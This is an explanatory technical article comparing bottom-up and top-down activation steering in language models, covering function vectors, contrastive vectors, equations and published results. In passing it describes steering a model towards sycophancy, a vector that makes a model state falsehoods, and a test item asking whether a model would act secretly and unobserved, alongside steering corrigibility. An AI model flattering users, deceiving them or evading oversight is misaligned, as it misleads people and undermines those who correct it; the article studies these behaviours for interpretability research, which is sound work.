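# Bottom-up and top-down activation steering in language models: which tasks each suits and how to compare them fairly

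## What activation steering is and what "bottom-up" and "top-down" mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without changing the weights set in training. The usual method adds a *steering vector*, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state partway through the computation. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 Chat a user's opinion that people should eat only dessert. The model wrote that this was a great idea when they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that it could not recommend such a diet when they subtracted the same vector.

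Researchers often sort the methods for building these vectors into two families. *Bottom-up* methods build the vector from individual parts of the model that carry information about a task. *Top-down* methods build it from the overall difference in activations between examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not. The names come from an argument about how to understand neural networks, and they fit steering methods only loosely.

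### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

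The additions come from two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information from earlier token positions to the current one. *MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position on its own. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the state of the last token after layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

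where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP layer and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, converted to the size of the residual stream. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 heads contribute to the final state.

Steering depends on the stream being a sum. Because each head adds its output independently, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution, average it over many prompts or swap it for another. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything in the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A researcher can therefore add a vector, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

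### In-context learning

Many steering vectors come from *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". Because the prompt never names the task, the model's activations must hold something equivalent to "give the colour" by the last arrow.

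Todd and colleagues tried a simple way of extracting a task from a model's activations. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a set of prompts demonstrating antonyms and averaged the residual stream at the last token. They then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no examples. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Across six tasks, the method raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to only 9.5%. A vector from one set of prompts can therefore make the model perform the task on another, but a plain average of the whole residual stream has only a weak effect.

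### The steering step

Most steering methods use the same equation. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, writes it, apart from notation, as

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The new state is the old state plus the *steering strength* $\alpha$ times the vector $\mathbf{v}$. The model runs normally up to layer $\ell$, the user adds the scaled vector at one or more token positions, and the remaining layers run on the altered state. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. The layers, components and token positions that the user alters make up the *intervention site*.

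Raising the strength usually makes the model worse in some way. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the model's open-ended answers, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range of multipliers.

The number $\alpha$ also has no common unit. Panickssery and colleagues multiply an average difference in activations by $\alpha$. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, first rescales such a vector to length one. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a method for making answers more truthful, scales the push by how much activations normally vary along the chosen direction. A strength of 2 might therefore change the output slightly under one convention but ruin it under another.

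### Where the two labels come from

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave a clear early statement of the bottom-up programme in *Zoom In*, an essay on a network that classifies images. They proposed studying individual neurons, and even individual weights, much as early biologists studied cells under a microscope. They found neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to cars and take input from neurons for wheels and windows. They called such a group of features, together with the weights between them, a *circuit*. Some neurons were hard to interpret this way, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to small transformers. It is usually called *mechanistic interpretability*.

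In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out the top-down alternative and used the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" for the contrast. They borrowed the contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where the Sherringtonian view explains thought by connections between individual neurons and the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. They classified mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and proposed studying the population-level pattern, the *representation*, instead.

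They argued against working only from the bottom up, partly because finding a circuit takes a lot of manual effort, and partly because some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to explain with circuits alone. They did not want bottom-up work to stop, and they allowed that the two approaches can overlap. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), makes the same distinction between them.

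*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) takes these labels from work on understanding models and applies them to steering. Its bottom-up example is the *function vector* of Todd and colleagues, which sums the average outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on in-context learning tasks. Its top-down example is the *in-context vector*, which comes from activation differences between paired examples.

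The distinction between "bottom-up" and "top-down" is less sharp for steering a model than for explaining it. Circuits and population-level patterns are rival kinds of explanation, but steering vectors from both approaches are lists of numbers of the same length, and a user adds them in the same way. The bottom-up programme was also never confined to single neurons, since Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction, meaning a combination of neurons in a layer.

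### Five choices inside each label

In practice, the methods differ in where the researcher reads activations, how they select the vector, where they insert it, how strong they make it and what data they need. "Bottom-up" and "top-down" mainly describe how the vector is selected, but each label has come to imply a particular combination of these choices.

Researchers can read activations from the outputs of single attention heads or from the residual stream, and their choice of token also matters. Panickssery and colleagues read the residual stream at the "A" or "B" that ends the answer to a multiple-choice question. Zou and colleagues use a template to ask the model how much of a concept a text contains, and by default they read the last token before the model would answer.

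The original distinction holds up best in how researchers select parts of the model. To build a function vector, the researcher scores every attention head by how much its output helps the model reach the right answer, then keeps only the top few. Contrastive methods skip that search. They average the differences between the two sides of the contrast, or take the direction along which those differences vary most. The researcher still has to choose a layer, however. Panickssery and colleagues tried all of them and chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama 2.

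A steering vector can be added at a different place in the model from where it was extracted. Todd and colleagues sum head outputs from several layers and add the result at a single layer, about a third of the way up. In-context vectors are added at every layer and token position, but papers differ on which activations they change. Panickssery and colleagues describe them as changing attention activations, while Brumley and colleagues add them to the residual stream.

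Addition is also not the only operation. Zou and colleagues list a *projection*, which removes whatever part of the state lies along the vector:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

They also list a conditional version of addition, which pushes the state further in whichever direction along $\mathbf{v}$ it already leans.

Most top-down methods let users adjust the steering strength. Function vectors are normally added without scaling, and when Brumley and colleagues tried varying their strength, the model's text became incoherent.

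The amount of data needed varies widely by method. Activation addition, the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two prompts, one for each side of the contrast. Panickssery and colleagues use hundreds of question pairs to average out noise. Zou and colleagues typically need between 5 and 128 examples, often without labels. Function vectors need demonstrations with known right answers, plus scrambled versions of them for testing the heads.

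| Method | Activations read at | Vector selected by | Added at | Strength | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Attention head outputs, last token | Causal effect of each head; sum of the top heads' averages | One layer, about a third of the way up | Fixed | Demonstrations with right answers, and scrambled copies |
| In-context vector | Every layer | Main direction of paired differences | Every layer and token position | Tuned | Contrasting pairs |
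| Activation addition | Residual stream, one layer | Difference between two prompts | Same layer, start of the prompt | Tuned | Two prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition | Residual stream at the answer letter | Mean difference | Same layer, all positions after the prompt | Tuned | Hundreds of multiple-choice pairs |
| Reading vector (representation engineering) | Last token of a template, or each token of a response | Main direction of paired differences | Chosen layers | Tuned | About 5 to 128 examples, labels optional |
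| Task vector | Whole state at the last token, one layer | Best layer on a development set | Overwrites the same position and layer | None | One prompt of demonstrations, and a development set |
| Inference-time intervention | Attention head outputs, last token | Heads by probe accuracy; direction by probe or mean difference | The chosen heads, at each new token | Tuned | Labelled true and false answers |
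| Sparse autoencoder feature | Whole state, one layer | Training without labels, then a search for the right feature | Usually the same layer | Tuned | Large unlabelled text, and a way to identify the feature |

Comparisons between the methods are hard to interpret because each method combines five choices. Brumley and colleagues added function vectors at one layer with a fixed strength, and in-context vectors at all layers with a strength they tuned for each task. This is defensible, since the methods' inventors recommend these procedures. But a gap between the two scores could come from any of the five choices, and the labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" describe only one or two of them.

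### Cases that fit neither label

Hendel and colleagues independently found *task vectors*, which are the most similar to function vectors. They run a prompt of demonstrations that ends in a dummy query, such as "Plum", and take the entire state at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then use it to replace the state at the same position in a run that contains only the real query. Across seven models, the procedure kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for the query alone.

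Brumley and colleagues group task vectors with function vectors, as methods that analyse the components causally involved in a task. Yet Hendel and colleagues choose only a layer, without identifying which heads matter, and move a population-level state. The grouping seems to depend more on the kind of task than on how the vectors are constructed. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does not make the bottom-up/top-down distinction and lists function vectors and in-context vectors together as concurrent work.

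Inference-time intervention mixes the two approaches. Li and colleagues train a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones. In a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probe on the best head classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, while the probes on many other heads did no better than chance. The method then shifts each top head's output along either its probe's direction or the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. So the choice of heads looks bottom-up, and the direction can be purely top-down.

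They also choose heads differently from the function-vector method, and the label does not reflect this difference. High probe accuracy shows that a head's output contains information about truth, but not that the head influences the answer. The causal test behind function vectors measures that influence.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are small networks trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They are bottom-up in that they continue the search for small, meaningful units that Olah and colleagues began. But an SAE can work on the whole hidden state, and each of its features is a direction in that state that can be used in the steering equation.

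Training an SAE needs no labels, but steering towards a particular concept still requires finding its feature, either through automatically written descriptions or by checking which features respond to labelled examples. Using labelled examples removes much of the advantage of training without labels. Wu and colleagues sort methods by whether they learn from labels, which is probably the more useful division for someone choosing a method.

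The last case is a different use of the term "function vector". Nadaf computes function vectors as mean differences, subtracting the average residual stream on 15 prompts without demonstrations from the average on 15 prompts with them, and does not select heads. Nadaf describes this method as contrastive activation addition in a function-vector setting. These vectors may well behave differently from those built from selected heads. Nadaf's work best at layers 2 to 8 in models of 32 or 42 layers, whereas the head-based vectors are usually added around layer 11 of a 32-layer model.

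The models differ too, so the gap may have more than one cause. Still, when a recent paper reports a result about "function vectors", it may be describing a method that others would call top-down. "Function vector" is more useful with its original meaning, and *difference-of-means vector* describes Nadaf's construction well.

### Functional and behavioural tasks

Brumley and colleagues also distinguish *functional tasks*, which have a specific correct output for each input, from *behavioural tasks*, which call for a broad shift in behaviour or writing style. Naming a country's capital is a functional task, because only "Paris" is correct for France. Continuing a negative restaurant review in a positive tone is a behavioural task, because many different continuations would succeed. They score functional tasks by whether the first word of the output matches the correct answer, and behavioural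 tasks by the share of outputs that a classifier accepts.

This division depends partly on the methods themselves. The causal test behind function vectors measures how much an attention head raises the probability of the correct next token. Naming a capital city has a correct next token, but a positive review has no single correct opening word, so for reviews the test gives less information about which heads matter, even before any steering begins.

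Some tasks fall between the two. Nadaf groups reversing a text's sentiment with antonyms and plurals, but scores the output by its overall polarity because no single word is the correct answer.

Translation moves from one category to the other as the text gets longer. Turning "hello" into "bonjour" is functional. A whole passage has many acceptable translations, and being in French is a general quality of the text, but the meaning must still match the source sentence by sentence. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector from single-word English–French pairs, yet it sometimes made GPT-J give the French word and then translate the entire sentence. A test of passage translation has to check both language and meaning, because a first-word score would miss the extra translation and a classifier that only detects French would accept a fluent mistranslation.

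## Building a function vector from attention heads

Averaging the whole residual stream over demonstration prompts gives a weak steering vector. Todd and colleagues built a much stronger one, the function vector, from the outputs of a few attention heads.

### The procedure

The method starts from a collection of tasks, each with a list of input–output pairs, such as countries and their capitals. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues assembled 100 prompts, each with ten example pairs followed by a new input. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so that its activations would reflect a task it had picked up. They then averaged the output of every attention head at the last token:

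$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts share, which is the task and the layout.

A second set of prompts has the answers shuffled among the examples, so that France might appear next to Lima. The layout stays the same, but the examples no longer show how to get from input to output, and the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

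They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ while replacing one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The change in the probability of the right answer $y$ is the head's *causal indirect effect*:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The term $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability of $y$ after the shuffled prompt, and $:=$ marks the replacement. If the effect is large, the head's average output supplies something that the shuffled examples lack and later layers can use.

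A single prompt gives a noisy estimate, so they averaged the effect over each task's shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$, and then over all tasks $T$:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T} \left[ \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \right]$$

For GPT-J, this meant 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. They left out tasks on which the model, even with ten examples, did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

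Finally, they ranked the heads by this average, put the top few into a set $A$, and summed those heads' average outputs for the task they wanted to trigger:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

The result is the function vector, which was added to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model.

The set $A$ is the same for every task, so an antonym vector and a capital-city vector come from the same heads and differ only in the averages. Todd and colleagues found that the high-scoring heads were fairly consistent across tasks. Most of these heads are in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

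Todd and colleagues add outputs from several layers at a single layer. They justify this by citing earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changed little, which suggests that nearby layers share roughly the same vector space.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A shuffled prompt ends with "France", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05. The researcher replaces the output of three heads, one at a time. To keep the example small, each head's average output has only three numbers.

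| Head | Probability of "Paris" after replacement | Causal indirect effect | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.06 | (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) |
| B | 0.06 | 0.01 | (0.9, 0.5, −0.3) |
| C | 0.09 | 0.04 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) |

Heads A and C have the largest effects, so the function vector is the sum of their average outputs, (0.5, 0.2, 0.2). If the residual stream at the chosen layer is (1.0, −0.6, 0.3) for a new prompt, adding the function vector changes it to (1.5, −0.4, 0.5).

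The procedure excludes head B, despite its having the largest output, because it barely affects the answer. Effects are used only to select heads, so A and C get equal weight even though A's effect is 50% larger than C's. The procedure also scores each head separately, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of A and C.

Real effects are at most about this size. The highest average for any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most heads have almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the distribution of scores peaks at zero and has a long tail of a few high values.

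### The original results

Todd and colleagues reported their main results on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. They tested the vectors on prompts with no examples and on prompts with shuffled examples.

| Model | No examples | With layer average | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With layer average | With function vector |
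|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | – | 57.1% | 32.5% | – | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | – | 83.8% | 52.3% | – | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only queries the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. GPT-J's 57.5% therefore means that, with the vector, it answered a little over half of those queries correctly. When Todd and colleagues removed this filter, GPT-J's accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and stayed about the same on the rest.

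The results behind these averages also vary widely by task. In a separate test on GPT-J, the function vector reached 83.2% on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 additional tasks, the average without examples was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

The comparison with the layer average probably overstates the advantage of selecting heads. Both figures for GPT-J appear to come from layer 9, which suits the function vector. On antonyms, the function vector scored 48.2% in the separate test, about twice the 24.3% that the layer average reached at layer 12. In the table, it scored six times as high as the layer average. The gap is also much smaller on shuffled examples, perhaps because the model can still learn from them what kind of answer to give.

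Todd and colleagues also tested the antonym vector in ordinary sentences. They inserted a word into a template such as "When I think of x, I usually" and added the vector at the last prompt token and at every generated token. They counted a trial as a success if the correct antonym appeared within five tokens. Across five templates, GPT-J succeeded in at most 2.7% of trials without the vector and in 46.0% to 67.7% with it.

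One of the templates ended with "can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J with the vector still gave the antonym 52.7% of the time, and wrote that "injure" was a synonym for "heal". The vector can therefore override the prompt's wording, which is useful for triggering a task but can make the text false.

All these models are several generations old. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on a much wider range of models and found far less consistent results. It also shows that the results depend heavily on the settings.

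### Choosing the settings

Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for the smallest Llama 2, 50 for GPT-NeoX and the middle-sized Llama 2, and 100 for the largest, or about 2–3% of each model's heads. They chose 10 for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off there. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to models that process images, reports that accuracy peaks at 6 to 12 heads and then declines as less informative heads add noise.

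Some tasks need a large set of heads. For the capital-cities task in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, Da Silva and colleagues found that the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and that it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translation out of English also needed more heads than most tasks. Summing half the heads hardly picks out individual parts of the model.

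The choice of layer follows from how the vector works. Adding it in the last third of the model has almost no effect, which suggests that it sets off a computation in the middle layers and does not simply make certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues support this with an argument about antonyms. Suppose the vector $v$ were a fixed offset from a word's representation $w$ to that of its antonym $w'$. Since each word is the antonym of the other,

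$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

which is possible only if $v = 0$. Yet one antonym vector works in both directions, so later layers must be doing something more complicated with it.

Adding the vector at a third of the model's depth is a rule of thumb. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used it for several models and found that it worked poorly for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the version before instruction training). A user with spare labelled examples can test every layer, which takes little compute once the vector exists.

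Todd and colleagues added the vector at a strength of 1. Da Silva and colleagues also tried strengths from 0.5 to 64, because the summed output of a few heads can be small compared with the residual stream. Changing the strength helped in many models, though the best value varied. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much as adding two different vectors for the same task.

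These results seem to conflict with those of Brumley and colleagues, whose model became incoherent when they varied the strength. The difference may lie in the scoring, because Da Silva and colleagues looked only at the most probable next token. Their test would not detect a vector that gives the right first word and then ruins the rest of the text.

The number of prompts seems to matter less. Davidson and colleagues kept the original numbers, 100 prompts for the averages and 25 for the causal effects. In the image experiments, four examples per prompt were enough. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports extracting a function vector from as few as one prompt. That method predicts what each head would output if it followed its average behaviour on ordinary text, then uses the difference between that prediction and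 the head's actual output.

The ranking must also track whether each head helps or hurts. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied heads that respond to the answers in the examples, using three small Pythia models and two kinds of numerical rule. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule. In one combination, the supporting and suppressing heads almost exactly cancelled each other out.

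Wang used a different test from Todd and colleagues to find candidate heads, and the models were not very good at the tasks (one model's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4% with only two possible answers). Still, the result is a good reason to rank heads by their signed effect, as the original procedure does, rather than by its absolute size. One group of heads suppressed the right answer on one rule but supported the right answer on antonyms, so averaging over tasks could hide a head that is useful for one of them.

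### Building the vector from instructions

Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of examples. Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so the researchers needed another uninformative prompt for comparison. They tried unrelated text to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. All three kinds of prompt led to nearly the same top heads.

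In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But most of the heads differed from those found using examples. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. The heads that the procedure finds therefore depend on how the prompt presents the task, as well as on the model.

### Function vector heads and induction heads

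Before the work on function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was the *induction head*. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to repeat it. The heads used to build a function vector also attend to earlier answers, but when Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's top ten on repeated random tokens, only three clearly behaved like induction heads.

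Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens, and for function vectors by its causal indirect effect. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score had no heads in common with the top 2% on the other. In the remaining five, the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since in most models function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

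To find out which heads the models relied on, Yin and Steinhardt replaced heads' outputs with their averages across tasks, which removes information about the particular prompt. Removing function vector heads this way reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples much more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Most of the apparent damage from removing induction heads came from those that were also function vector heads. When they left those in place, removing other induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

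The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because the researchers selected them for raising the probability of the right answer after a set of examples and then judged them by accuracy on the same kind of prompt. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. The comparison between induction heads and random heads does not have this bias.

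Earlier studies had also defined in-context learning differently, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning more than removing function vector heads did in all but the smallest models.

Induction heads also emerge earlier in training than function vector heads. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function vector mechanism. Their suggestion does not explain the function vector heads that never scored highly for induction.

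Another possibility is that the heads that seem to change from induction heads into function vector heads actually do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy, which is hard to explain if accuracy depends on heads that do both jobs. Removing induction heads during training would test more directly whether function vector heads depend on them.

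### The cost of the search, and a faster method

The causal search takes a lot of compute because it runs the model once per head on every shuffled prompt. GPT-J has 448 heads, so 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks require about 200,000 runs. The largest Llama 2 has 5,120 heads, so 25 prompts for a single task would require 128,000 runs. A user who keeps the same heads for all tasks does the search only once per model, and then only has to compute new averages for each new task.

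Gradients offer a shortcut. A gradient measures how much the probability of the right answer would change if each number in a head's output changed slightly, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all heads at once. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses them to approximate the causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \approx \left(\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde{p})\right) \cdot \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

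The first factor is the change the replacement would make to the head's output, and the second is the gradient. The approximation treats the model as linear between the two outputs, so it can be inaccurate when they differ greatly.

Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*. It works backwards from the model's answer and divides the credit among the components that contributed to it, with special rules for the operations that make ordinary gradients noisy. They applied it to instructions, marking by hand the words that define each task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". A head scores highly if its attention to those words contributes to the right answer.

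Relevance propagation was about 500 times faster than the causal search, on average across three models. For Llama 3.1 8B, one graphics card processed about 1,300 samples a minute with relevance propagation and 1.6 with the causal search. These figures exclude the work of marking the words.

The new method also improved accuracy, by up to 19.4 percentage points, when Pham and colleagues used one set of 20 heads for all tasks. Capitalisation and translation worked properly only with heads chosen by this method. When they chose separate heads for each task, the causal search did about as well, so the gain in speed is more general than the gain in accuracy.

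They also put each head's average output back at that head's own position instead of adding the sum at one layer, so there was no need to choose a layer. This raised accuracy in every model, by up to 15.6 points. Todd and colleagues had tried much the same thing on GPT-J and found little difference on average, so the benefit may depend on the model or on the use of instructions.

Pham and colleagues illustrate the combined method with English-to-Spanish translation. Given a sentence about loving Yellowstone National Park, Llama 3.2 3B with the standard function vector replied in English. With the combined method, it switched to Spanish after two words but asked a question about Yellowstone instead of translating the sentence.

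The two ways of choosing heads produced mostly different sets, but the sets gave similar accuracy when heads were chosen separately for each task. A high-scoring set is therefore enough to trigger a task, but other sets may work too.

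## Building a steering vector from contrasting examples

The causal search used to find function vectors requires a correct next token, which a behaviour such as politeness does not have. Contrastive methods instead compare activations on text with and without the behaviour.

### The procedure

The first step is to write the pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions about a model's own attitudes. One question is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and the choices are A for "No" and B for "Yes". To make a pair, the researcher adds B to the end of one copy of the question and A to the end of another, so the two differ only in the last letter.

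The researcher then runs the model on both copies and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position. That position is the answer letter for these questions and often the last token for ordinary sentences. Next, the researcher combines the differences between the paired activations into a single vector.

Tan and colleagues chose the layer by testing every one on held-out questions. They picked layer 13 for the smaller Llama 2 Chat, as Panickssery and colleagues did, and layer 21 of 40 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. When they repeated the search on the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was almost always the same, so a bad choice of layer does not explain those failures.

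The user also chooses a strength, usually by trying several values on held-out prompts, then adds the scaled vector while the model processes new text. Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token. Others add it at every generated token, and some also add it at every prompt token.

### Difference of means and principal components

Let $\mathbf{h}_i^+$ be the activation on the example in pair $i$ that shows the behaviour, $\mathbf{h}_i^-$ the activation on its partner, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^+ - \mathbf{h}_i^-$ the difference. The difference-of-means vector over $N$ pairs is

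$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \boldsymbol{\delta}_i = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-$$

The average of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two sets' averages, so the calculation does not depend on how the examples are paired. Choosing matched pairs still helps because it keeps the two sets alike in other respects.

The main alternative is the first *principal component* of the differences, the direction along which they vary most:

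$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{PC}} = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathbf{u}^\top (\boldsymbol{\delta}_i - \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}) \right)^2$$

Here $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is the average difference, which the difference of means keeps. This formula discards it by subtracting it before measuring variation.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose each activation has only two values. The first rises with formality, and the second depends on unrelated features of the wording.

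| Pair | Formal version | Informal version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, −2) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |

The difference of means is (3, 0), which changes only formality. The differences all have the same first number, while their second numbers have a variance of 2.5, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Adding the difference of means to a new state of (1, 2) gives (4, 2). Adding the principal component to the same state at a strength of 3 gives (1, 5), which is no more formal than the original state.

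*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the extreme case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector, but the principal component is undefined because the differences don't vary. More generally, the two methods give different directions when the pairs' differences vary mostly along a direction other than their average.

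Much depends on how the researcher centres the data. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers the version above and another that centres each pair on its own midpoint. The second version turns each pair into two points, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i/2$ and $-\boldsymbol{\delta}_i/2$. These average to zero, so the shift survives. Apart from a constant factor, the method then maximises

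$$(\mathbf{u}^\top \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}})^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{u}^\top \boldsymbol{\delta})$$

In the example, this comes to 9 along the first axis and 2.5 along the second, so the method picks formality. If the second numbers of the differences were twice as large, the second axis would score 10 and the method would pick the unrelated wording. The method therefore tolerates some noise, but less than the difference of means. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so *EasySteer* reverses the component if the examples with the behaviour score lower along it, on average, than the examples without.

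Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in the smaller Llama 2 Chat, using the same layer for all of them. Steering with the difference of means gave the highest accuracy on every behaviour and averaged about 75%. The principal component of the differences averaged 53%, and a vector from a trained classifier averaged 57%.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the principal component. Im and Li tried strengths from 0.5 to 3 for every method, but their principal components have length one, while the difference of means keeps its natural length. The range could have been too low for the shorter principal components. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because when they plotted the activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to one's goals), the two groups overlapped along the principal component and separated along the difference of means.

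Im and Li also prove that adding the difference of means to the activations without the behaviour brings them closer to their partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. Because the theorem concerns only distances between activations, it does not guarantee that this vector has the best effect on the model's output.

The two methods sometimes give very similar directions, as in earlier work on sentiment that Tan and colleagues cite. They preferred the difference of means partly because its length is the average gap between the two groups, so steering at a strength of 1 always shifts activations by that gap.

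### In-context vectors

Brumley and colleagues build an in-context vector from the main direction of the differences between paired demonstrations. For functional tasks, each demonstration is a question followed by an answer. One might be "France" followed by "Paris", and the other "France" followed by a random string of one to five words. For behavioural tasks, each pair is just two texts, such as a one-star restaurant review and a positive rewrite of it by GPT-4.

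They add the vector at every layer and token position, and for each task they keep the best combination of strength and number of demonstrations. The demonstrations' format also affects the results considerably.

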